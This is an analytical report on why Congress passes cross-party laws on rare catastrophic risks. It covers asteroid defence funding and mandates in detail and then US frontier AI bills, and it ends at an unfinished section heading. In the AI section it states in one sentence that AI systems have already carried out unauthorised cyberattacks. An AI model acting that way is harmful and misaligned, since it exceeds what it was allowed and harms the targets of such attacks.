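# Cross-party law on rare catastrophic risks, from asteroid defence to frontier AI

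## What counts as a rare catastrophic risk, and why legislators usually neglect it

A rare catastrophic risk is a danger that is unlikely in any one year but would kill very many people, or disable society, if it happened. The standard example is a large asteroid striking the Earth. Lists of such risks usually also include nuclear war, severe pandemics and, in recent years, frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a handful of companies build.

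The United States Congress has occasionally passed laws against dangers of this kind with votes from both parties, and has funded some of those laws for decades. On most theories of how politicians behave, such laws should hardly exist. For example, a member who votes to fund an asteroid search will almost certainly have left office before any asteroid arrives, and few constituents will ever ask about the vote. Some political conditions must have made these laws possible. If we can identify those conditions, we can check whether they hold for the oversight of frontier AI as of December 2026.

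*Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, defines catastrophic risks by harm alone, as either heavy loss of life in a large population or enormous damage to property. The economists add that such events tend to be rare and that their sizes tend to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outliers are a real possibility, so past disasters are a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be. The definition used here also requires low annual odds, because those odds are supposedly why legislators neglect these risks.

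### Which laws count, and how Congress makes them

In this report, a cross-party law is a statute that members of both parties sponsored and that passed with substantial votes from each. A durable law is one that is still in force, funded and carried out after control of Congress or the White House changes hands.

A unanimous resolution, such as a House declaration of concern about asteroids, meets neither definition because no agency has to act on it. A statute that sets a task and never gets the money for it may be cross-party, but it isn't durable. Some laws can be hard to classify. A 2005 law told NASA to find, by 2020, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to the Earth's) that measure 140 metres or more. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, averaged three estimates and put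 the share found by mid-2023 at about 46 percent.

Such gaps arise easily because Congress orders work in one law and funds it in another. An authorization directs an agency to do something, and an appropriation, which Congress must pass every year, pays for it. Congress set the asteroid goal in a NASA authorization and used the fiscal 2008 spending bill to request a study of how to meet it, as The Space Review noted.

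Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of the 100 votes, and neither party normally has 60 seats, so most major laws need support from both. A cross-party Senate vote is therefore partly a result of this rule and doesn't prove that both parties were enthusiastic. Sponsors of small measures often avoid a separate fight by attaching them to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes almost every year, such as the defence authorization (the NDAA). Support for the measure itself is then hard to count, because the roll call covers the whole bill and a senator who voted for it may never have read the clause in question.

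Two more terms matter mostly for AI. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. AP's news report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) described lawmakers as still divided over whether federal AI rules should preempt the growing number of state ones. A lame-duck session is the period between a November election and the start of the new Congress in early January, when defeated and retiring members can still vote. Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the session dies. As of December 2026, Congress is in a lame-duck session, and Democrats are due to take control in the new year.

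### What an asteroid costs in an average year

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a common one is by expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its harm. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a law article on hazardous government research, gives the example of a 1-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths, which has the same expected loss as 100 certain deaths.

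For asteroids the numbers come from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a study that Congress had requested. These are some of its rough long-run averages:

| Diameter of object | Scale of damage | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Local | 10 | 2,000 years |
| 140 m | Regional | 300 | 30,000 years |
| 1 km | Possible global catastrophe | 100,000 | 700,000 years |
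| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million | 100 million years |

The council's model put the threshold of global catastrophe at 1.5 kilometres, where an impact would kill a tenth of humanity, with the toll rising to everyone for objects above 10 kilometres. A tenth of the world's population in 2010 was roughly 680 million people. Spread over 700,000 years, the average interval between impacts by 1-kilometre objects, that is about 970 deaths a year. This estimate is crude, because using the 1-kilometre interval overstates how often 1.5-kilometre objects arrive, while leaving out larger, deadlier objects and the more common small impacts understates the toll. The council's full calculation across all sizes gave a similar figure of somewhat over 1,000 deaths a year for the period before systematic searches began.

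By about 2009 astronomers had found nearly 85 percent of the objects larger than 1 kilometre, and none of those had a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. The expected toll fell to 91 deaths a year, about half of them from large objects not yet found. A NASA report of 2003 had projected roughly 150 for 2008, according to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The search lowered the expected toll by reducing uncertainty, without changing any asteroid's course, and the council compared it to looking both ways before crossing a street.

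Asteroid impacts are hard to campaign on because they kill an estimated average of only 91 people a year worldwide. The council compared this with 36,000 deaths from earthquakes, 1.2 million from traffic and 5 million from tobacco, and only shark attacks, at three to seven, ranked lower. The American share, in proportion to population, would be about four deaths a year, or roughly one per century in each of the 435 House districts. These averages come from extremely rare years with enormous death tolls, and in almost every year the actual number is zero.

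In *Minority Opinion*, Boslough (2010) objected that the steering committee had removed the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 climate-change deaths a year from the draft table of comparisons. The committee answered that no reliable estimate existed. An expected loss means little to most people until it is compared with another danger, and the choice of that danger can be political.

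The same hazard looks larger when expressed as a chance per lifetime. Nugent and colleagues simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and counted three impacts, or about 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplied by an estimated 22,800 objects of 140 metres or more, that gives one impact about every 11,000 years. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three impacts, and one fewer or one more would have changed the interval to about 17,000 or 8,000 years. Over a lifetime of 71 years, the chance of an impact somewhere on Earth is about 1 in 155, which Nugent and colleagues point out is higher than a person's chance of being struck by lightning. The comparison exaggerates the danger from asteroids, because lightning harms the person it strikes, whereas three-quarters of impacts killed nobody in an earlier model that the National Research Council used.

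### Why voters, terms of office and memory all favour neglect

The best evidence for political neglect concerns voters, and it comes from floods, storms and earthquakes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether Americans reward the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, on preparation before one, or on both. They took the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and matched the results, county by county across almost the whole country, with federal spending records and a database of disaster damage. Their model, in words, was:

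*incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error*

The county effect controls for constant differences between counties, and the year effect controls for nationwide changes, so the estimates rest on changes within a county from one election to the next. Damage and both kinds of spending are measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per head over the three years before the vote.

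Relief spending won votes for the incumbent party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. In the fuller specification, the coefficient on relief, β₂, was 0.454 and clearly above zero, which means that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a head gained the incumbent party about 0.77 percentage points. Each extra vote cost about $27,000. The coefficient on preparedness, β₃, was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

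Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in disaster preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent, about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later years, assuming a 4 percent interest rate and a 6 percent yearly loss of effectiveness, the saving rose to about $15 per dollar. Given the standard error on the 0.105 percent estimate, the first-cycle saving could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13 per dollar. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so additional projects would presumably return less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge.

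Voters seem to behave this way partly because of who receives the money. Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it served shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is on shared goods, and only 0.4 percent of it went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward a more personal kind. Asteroid surveys are an extreme case of a shared good because they help protect everyone.

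*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, presents voters as keener on preparedness than legislators assume. If so, politicians neglect prevention because they misread the public, which is a serious objection to blaming voters. This finding and Healy and Malhotra's can both be true, since people may favour preparedness when asked but forget it when they vote. Healy and Malhotra also found a hint that visibility matters. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for well-publicised local preparedness, and the change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable there than elsewhere. They concede that other differences between the counties might explain this. Their main results also concern presidents rather than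 legislators. A preliminary look at Senate races again put the effect of preparedness near zero, but too imprecisely to settle much.

The estimate for preparedness was zero, which means that voters did not reward prevention but did not measurably punish it either. A legislator with a personal reason to care about asteroids can therefore act with little risk of losing votes, so long as the programme is cheap and nobody powerful objects.

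Another explanation for neglect is that politicians serve limited terms. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that such officials steeply discount unlikely disasters because a successor will probably take the blame for their inaction. The asteroid figures support his argument, since at one impact every 11,000 years, the chance of a 140-metre object hitting Earth during a senator's six-year term is about 1 in 1,800. Lipsitch (2016) argues that firms, institutions and governments can have rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as less likely than they are, and calls the resulting lack of protection a form of market failure.

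But many members of Congress serve for decades, longer than any single term, and agency staff stay longer still. Healy and Malhotra also found little sign that a project's timing affects how people vote. About 45 percent of preparedness money went to projects that started and finished within one presidential term, and voters did not reward those projects more than longer ones. This is only a partial test, since a levee finished in three years may not face a flood for another twenty. But it suggests that longer terms alone would not end the neglect.

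A third explanation is that nobody remembers such a disaster. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts these risks with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn to solve that problem because they see the fish running out, but they can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener names three mechanisms. People judge likelihood by how easily they recall examples, and here they have none to recall (the "unavailability heuristic"). Their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims ("mass numbing"). And the threat of punishment deters less when the disaster would wipe out the courts and voters who might impose it ("underdeterrence").

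Johnson illustrates how uneven the resulting standards can be. American regulators often step in when a private product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet in 2000 a government laboratory started up a particle collider after one risk model had put the upper limit on the chance of a planet-destroying accident at 1 in 10,000. All serious critics thought the true odds were small, but taken at face value, that upper limit equals more than 700,000 expected deaths.

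*Preparation versus relief* (2021), Washington University's account of a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not to a lack of personal experience of disasters. Any effect of experience may also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in the polls that Healy and Malhotra cite, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. Differences in the wording of the two questions explain some of the fall, but surely not all of it.

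Wiener also predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. A survey on AI found the reverse. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, put 18 scenarios, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation, to 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they rated the existential risks in particular as more likely. The expert sample is weak because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers invited took part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that experts who build AI may have reasons to play down its dangers. But if the public already rates a danger this highly, the unavailability heuristic can't be the main thing stopping Congress from acting.

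### Does AI belong in the class?

An AI catastrophe counts as a low-probability risk only if it is unlikely in any one year. Astronomers estimate the odds of an asteroid impact by counting objects, correcting for the ones their telescopes miss and projecting the orbits forward. Nugent and colleagues collected estimates for 140-metre impacts going back to 1941, which range from about 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, a fiftyfold spread. Even those published since 2018 differ about ninefold. Asteroids are different from AI because more telescope time can shrink the disagreement, and each object found leaves fewer undiscovered.

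Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are judgments, and they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record on past questions) gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the panel put five of those risks above 10 percent. The five include inequality and environmental harm as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so "catastrophic" there covers much more than mass death.

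Some of the best-known people in AI don't think the risk is low. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, last year put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP. That is more than sixty times the superforecasters' figure, although the two estimates are not for quite the same event. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

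AI counts as a rare catastrophic risk on the superforecasters' estimate but not on Amodei's. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000 a year, the same order of magnitude as the odds of a 140-metre asteroid impact. Amodei gave no date for his 1 in 4, but assuming a thirty-year period, it is nearly 1 percent a year, about a hundred times the asteroid's odds. At that level, small probability cannot explain why legislators neglect AI.

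Nobody can yet settle whether frontier AI is a rare catastrophic risk, so it is best treated as a disputed case. As with asteroids, the catastrophe itself has no precedent, but the danger is less obscure. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and AI systems have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. If Congress still fails to act, cost and opposition may explain it better than inattention, including opposition from a president who, AP reports, has bristled at anything that might slow the industry.

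### How the cases were chosen, and what they can prove

Asteroid defence is the main case because legislators had the most reason to neglect it. An impact was unlikely, there had been few if any American victims, and there was nobody to give disaster relief to. Four other cases serve as checks because each differs from asteroids. Ozone depletion involved an industry with money at stake, nuclear weapons involved a foreign adversary, and pandemics are a catastrophe that many voters have lived through. Chemical plants are an example of a law that lapsed, since Congress let the federal programme for securing them against terrorists expire in 2023.

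This list is short and consists mostly of successes. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means picking cases by their outcome and then looking for what they have in common. Even if every successful law had a determined sponsor, dozens of failed bills may have had one too, and we couldn't tell from a list of successes. There are also more explanations than cases, with six candidate conditions for five dangers: public alarm, a remedy that a law can name, cheap monitoring, weak opposition from those who pay, parties that haven't taken sides, and persistent sponsors. Healy and Malhotra had 15,561 county-level results and still couldn't say for certain why voters ignore preparedness.

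The cases also aren't independent, because the same institution handled all of them, sometimes with the same members, and drafters copy laws they have seen work. Even so, a few cases can disprove a claim. One durable law that passed without public alarm shows that alarm isn't necessary, and one failure despite an agreed remedy shows that a remedy isn't sufficient. A condition that survives several such tests is worth taking seriously for AI, though it remains a conjecture about causes.

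## How the United States came to legislate on asteroids

American law on asteroids consists mostly of short passages in long bills about NASA, the civilian space agency. Congress ordered a first study in 1990 and in 2005 set the numerical goal that NASA is still working towards. Substantial funding came years later, for reasons that had little to do with the goal.

### The first mandates, 1990 to 1998

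In 1989 the asteroid 4581 Asclepius passed close to the Earth, and Congress ordered a study known as Spaceguard in the 1990 NASA authorization. *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, a presentation by the Planetary Society, an advocacy group that lobbies for asteroid searches, pairs the two in a timeline of events and laws.

The House then asked for an actual survey. Its science committee, under George Brown, a California Democrat, drafted legislation directing NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across within ten years. Sources disagree on the year. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025), from the news site SpacePolicyOnline, gives 1995, while The Planetary Society gives "1994/95". The year 1994 is more likely, because Brown chaired the committee only until January 1995, when Republicans took control of the House.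 That would place the request in the same year that Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter.

The request appeared in a House bill, not a statute, so NASA had no legal duty to act on it. After several years of prodding from one committee, the agency adopted the goal anyway in 1998 and began the first sustained American search for dangerous asteroids, on roughly $4 million a year.

That search went well, partly because large asteroids are the easiest to see. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that NASA met the ten-year target, although the National Research Council's figure of nearly 85 percent found by about 2009 suggests that it was slightly late.

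### The Survey Act of 2005

Brown died in 1999, and the committee named its next asteroid measure after him. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act became law as part of the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, which Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, had introduced that June. Brown was a Democrat, but Republicans held both chambers and the White House when the act passed. The House and Senate approved the final text five days apart in December, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 December.

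The Survey Act added the detection of hazardous asteroids and comets to NASA's official purposes. It gave NASA 15 years, until the end of 2020, to catalogue 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres across.

The wording gave NASA considerable leeway. Congress called the 90 percent a goal and attached no penalty or funding. It also measured completion against "statistically predicted populations", because nobody knows how many such objects exist. If astronomers raise their estimate of the total, the percentage found falls even if the number found stays the same.

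The same law set policy for the whole agency, from aeronautics to the repair of the Hubble telescope, so its passage is weak evidence that many members of Congress cared about asteroids. It also told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. NASA missed that date too, and in early 2026 it was planning a landing for 2028.

### Where the money came from

For five years after the Survey Act, NASA searched for asteroids on less than $4 million a year, about 0.02 percent of its spending. NASA headquarters had a larger budget for staff travel, as Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, points out. Casey Dreier is The Planetary Society's chief of space policy, and he set what the White House requested each year beside what NASA actually got. These are selected years from his figures, in millions of dollars:

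| Fiscal year | Request | Actual | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | Plans for astronauts to visit an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | Plan to move a small asteroid into lunar orbit |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for DART |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Congress adds more for DART |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally proposes DART |

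NASA's first big request for money to find asteroids, for fiscal 2011, came just after the Obama administration decided to cancel Constellation, an over-budget programme to send astronauts back to the Moon. A review committee had suggested a near-Earth asteroid as an interim destination, and NASA needed to find asteroids before it could send astronauts to them. Its budget request described asteroids as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Congress provided only $7.8 million that year and met the larger request a year later.

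The second jump, for fiscal 2014, accompanied another spaceflight plan. NASA proposed using a robotic spacecraft to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would explore it. The agency asked for twice as much money for the search, partly, it said, to help find a suitable target.

Most of the third jump came from DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft that later struck an asteroid to change its orbit. Congress gave DART money in fiscal 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed the mission, although Dreier's table shows that NASA was already spending $6.4 million on it in 2016. Dreier attributes Congress's sudden interest to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and had no other planetary mission of its own in development.

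From fiscal 2008 to 2019, the programme received $485 million. About $45 million of that, or 9 percent, exceeded the White House's request for the year. The White House had requested the rest of the growth before Congress funded it. A request doesn't reflect only what NASA wants, since the White House edits it and officials can guess what Congress will accept. NASA's 2019 request for DART came after Congress had funded it for two years in a row.

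Since 2019 annual funding for planetary defence has depended mainly on which spacecraft NASA was building. Planetary defence received $135.5 million in fiscal 2023, and The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a guide for volunteer lobbyists, describes a programme of about $200 million a year. For fiscal 2024, the White House requested $209.7 million for a single telescope.

Little of this growth has gone to the telescopes now searching for asteroids. The observation programme had $40.5 million in fiscal 2014 and $41 million in fiscal 2025, a cut after inflation. Over the same decade, astronomers went from finding nearly 500 140-metre objects a year to about 400. DART tested a way to deflect asteroids and was never meant to find them, so although the budget is forty times larger than in 2009, the search is nowhere near forty times faster.

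### An office without a statute

In January 2016 NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run its asteroid work. In a 2014 audit, NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, had found a single executive managing a loose collection of research projects and recommended a formal programme. Officials used that recommendation to justify the new office, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

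A budget change two years later may have mattered as much. In fiscal 2018 NASA moved asteroid work out of a research account and made it a major programme with its own budget line, alongside the Mars programme. This allowed NASA to plan a series of small and medium-sized spacecraft. Before that, an asteroid-hunting telescope had to compete with missions that scientists wanted for discovery, and did badly. The auditors cite a NASA advisory group that linked the telescope's difficulties to scientists' low regard for applied work.

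### NEO Surveyor and the fiscal 2023 shortfall

NASA has little prospect of reaching the 2005 goal soon without the NEO Surveyor telescope. Many asteroids are as dark as coal and reflect little light to ground-based telescopes, and others approach from the direction of the Sun, where glare hides them. NEO Surveyor will detect the heat that asteroids give off, which also lets astronomers judge their size more accurately than visible light does. It will work from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, behind a sunshade 6 metres long. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90 percent in ten to twelve years.

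The project began with a concept study in 2016 and then ran short of money more than once. In fiscal 2021, NASA gave it less than the project had requested. For fiscal 2023, the NASA Office of Inspector General found, the agency had projected a need of $174.2 million, but the project received $90 million, just over half. Congress had still more than doubled the White House's request of about $40 million.

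In 2022 Congress directed NASA to prioritise the NEO Surveyor telescope and to report every year until the agency reached the 90 percent goal. The order was in the NASA Authorization Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, a large law on semiconductors and research. But an authorization does not itself provide money, and the same Congress went on to underfund the telescope.

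NASA had to replan the mission. In May 2021 it had estimated a total cost of $896 million to $991 million and a launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022 the estimate was $1.595 billion, with a launch no later than June 2028. The auditors blame funding constraints for the increase, $136 million of which came from renegotiating two contracts after the delay. But the 2021 range was preliminary, and early estimates for spacecraft tend to be low, so some of the extra $600 million or more would probably have been needed even with full funding.

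GAO, the audit arm of Congress, reported in July 2026 that NEO Surveyor had stayed on schedule and within its $1.229 billion development baseline since the replan. The $1.6 billion total also includes early design and operations. The project had submitted a lower development estimate in January, but NASA had not yet finalised it. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready.

The formal launch commitment is still June 2028, but the team is aiming for an earlier date. Amy Mainzer, who leads the mission, told a House hearing in May 2025 that the telescope would launch in late 2027, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives September 2027. If it launches then and performs as planned, NASA will reach the 90 percent goal between 2037 and 2039, 17 to 19 years after the deadline.

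### The missed goal, and what remains weak

By the end of 2020, when the 15 years ran out, NASA had found fewer than half of the objects Congress wanted it to find. The figure given at the May 2025 hearing was 44 percent, and the NASA Office of Inspector General gives about 45 percent for April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014. Nugent and colleagues' estimate for mid-2023 was slightly higher than both, presumably because they used a different estimate of the total number of objects.

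Ground telescopes alone would need decades to finish. If there are about 25,000 objects of this size, raising the share found from 45 to 90 percent means finding another 11,250, which would take about 28 years at 400 a year. NASA has said it would need at least 30 years without the new telescope.

The auditors' main explanation is that the search never had enough money to meet the deadline, despite public support, instructions from Congress and several expert studies. They also found that in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant oversaw planetary defence, with help from a contractor. That was hardly more than in 2014, when the inspector general complained that the office had too few staff. Part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three full-time employees. The office is responsible for a plan with 8 goals and 42 tasks, and NASA officials had little or no way to measure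 progress on four of the goals.

NASA knew about these problems. Its policy office drafted an independent assessment in July 2023 but never released it, because staff expected resistance from the agency's leaders. The planetary defence office wrote its own reorganisation plan that September, asking for a more senior director and a deputy, and presented it to managers in March 2024. The plan had led to no changes by January 2025. NASA announced in March 2025 that it was closing the policy office.

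Some of the equipment is also in poor condition. The telescopes that NASA uses for asteroid surveys are over 21 years old on average, and staff at one observatory need to replace two old cameras. The main radar for measuring asteroids, at Goldstone in California, is due to be out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should increase detections about tenfold, and astronomers will need other telescopes to follow up those discoveries and determine their orbits. The auditors found no clear plan for who would do this or pay for it.

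The budget projections they reviewed also showed planetary defence funding falling sharply after fiscal 2027, with no spacecraft to follow NEO Surveyor. In April 2029 Apophis, an asteroid about 370 metres wide, will miss the Earth by less than 20,000 miles, giving NASA an opportunity to study it. An object of that size passes this close about once in 7,500 years. NASA had planned to send an existing spacecraft, but in its fiscal 2026 budget the White House proposed cancelling that mission.

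The inspector general made six recommendations, including stable funding for NEO Surveyor, a long-range plan and a proper management structure. NASA agreed with them in full or in part. But it had also accepted the 2014 recommendations, and eleven years later the office still had one full-time official, so NASA's agreement is weak evidence that much will change.

The Survey Act has remained law through several changes of party control, but in its first five years NASA did not have enough money to carry it out. From about fiscal 2012 it also had real funding, so it counts as durable in the sense used here from then on. It has still failed to meet its own goal.

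### The bills and budgets of 2026

Members of both parties still support the programme. At the May 2025 hearing, Mike Haridopolos, the Florida Republican who chaired it, and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, the senior Democrat, both supported planetary defence. Asteroid 2024 YR4, which had briefly looked as if it might hit the Earth in 2032, had revived their colleagues' interest. Foushee worried about funding because the White House had just proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent.

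Haridopolos and Foushee then joined the House science committee's two leaders, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, in sponsoring the NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026, which they introduced on 30 January. The committee approved it five days later by 37 votes to none, after considering more than three dozen amendments, most of which passed without a recorded vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, sponsored a separate NASA bill, and their committee approved it on 4 March, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026).

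In June the House bill had gone no further than the committee's 37–0 vote, according to the online bill tracker wtfvote.us (*NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026). *House Committee Approves New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026) reports that the full House passed a NASA authorization in 2024 but the Senate never took it up. If neither bill becomes law before this Congress ends, sponsors will have to start again in the next one. The 2022 act, including its order to prioritise NEO Surveyor, would remain in force in the meantime.

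Spending bills offer better evidence of what Congress will do under pressure. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for $18.8 billion for NASA, and Congress gave it $24.4 billion, about the same as the year before. The House passed the package by 397 votes to 28. A day earlier it had split almost entirely by party, 214 to 212, over the rules for debating it, according to *House Passes Final FY2026 Funding Bill For NASA, Senate is Next*. The package also funded the Justice, Energy and Interior departments, among others, so the final vote was not specifically about asteroids. Still, members of both parties rejected a cut that would have fallen heavily on the part of NASA that runs planetary defence.

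The White House tried again for fiscal 2027, proposing to cut NASA's funding by more than 20 percent, as GAO noted. Congress put off the decision with a stopgap measure, which the House cleared on 1 September, to keep the government running until 11 December, after the midterm elections (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Congress and the White House are still far apart on NASA's budget as NEO Surveyor's launch year approaches.

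### Did events drive the laws, and NASA the money?

The Planetary Society concludes from this history that "external events drive policy" and "internal events drive funding". On this account, an impact or a close approach prompts Congress to write a mandate, but money follows only when finding asteroids helps NASA with something else it wants to do.

The dates of the early mandates fit a pattern of Congress acting soon after an asteroid or comet event. The 1990 study came a year after the asteroid Asclepius passed close to Earth, and the request for a survey of large asteroids came within about a year of a comet's impact on Jupiter. Astronomers discovered the asteroid Apophis in 2004, and Congress passed the Survey Act in 2005. After a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, a 2014 House authorization repeated the 140-metre goal. The timeline lists no events or mandates for the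 years between the Jupiter impact and the discovery of Apophis.

But asteroids pass close to Earth so often that one can find a close approach before almost any law. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory identified 53 objects, most of them small, that might pass nearer than the Moon in 2025 alone. Some alarming approaches led to no mandate at the time. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid at least 60 metres wide on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit, and in June 2020 they spotted another, perhaps 200 metres wide, only after it had gone by. The 2022 act doesn't fit the pattern well either. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes it as a response to the missed deadline, so it was prompted by an earlier law's numerical target and deadline rather than by an outside event.

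The evidence on funding is strongest for the years up to 2014. The Survey Act brought no noticeable increase for five years. Requests then rose twice, and NASA justified them both times by pointing to astronauts. Dreier notes that the White House had already settled the fiscal 2014 request when the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded, so the meteor can't explain that year's doubling. Congress didn't need the meteor to persuade it to pay either, since it had met the fiscal 2012 request in full.

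The fiscal 2011 request is harder to interpret. The National Research Council had just published *Defending Planet Earth*, a study Congress had ordered, which gave examples of what a larger budget would buy. NASA cited both the study and its plans for astronauts. So a mandate may eventually have led to money after all, through the study, but we can't tell from the budget figures how much each argument counted.

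The claim that NASA drove the funding is weaker for the years after 2016. Congress appropriated more than the White House had requested in fiscal 2017, 2018 and 2023, and it rejected the cuts proposed for 2026. In 2023 the administration tried to limit the telescope's funding. If Dreier is right about DART, Congress added money in 2017 and 2018 because a Maryland laboratory was about to run out of planetary missions, not because of an asteroid scare or a need inside NASA.

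## What Congress and the states have done about frontier AI

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI comparable to the asteroid Survey Act, which set a numerical goal and a deadline. By early December 2026, members had introduced many bills, several with sponsors from both parties, and three states had passed their own laws. The White House had also acted, mostly through executive orders and a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

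### From the Senate's roadmap to a 99–1 vote

In May 2024 a working group of two Democratic and two Republican senators, led by Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. It proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research and left any safety rules to committees. The roadmap itself imposed no duties.

That December, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check the most powerful models, before release, for dangers involving biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The bill had almost no time to pass, because that Congress ended about two weeks later, when Romney also retired.

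On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, describes the moratorium as much broader than the limits on state law that House members proposed a year later.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Senators who wanted strict federal rules could also vote the same way as those who wanted none but objected to overriding their states. The vote left state legislatures free to act, but it didn't commit any senator to supporting a federal law.

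The dispute continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed courts or Congress to override those laws.

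Between the vote and the order, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers). Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model, and hand over code and other details on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. Within about a year the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

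The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has not passed, would gather evidence first and leave the main decision for later, as NASA's 1990 asteroid study did. It would be much harsher on companies in the meantime, since the asteroid study did not require any company to stop doing anything.

### The FRONTIER Act

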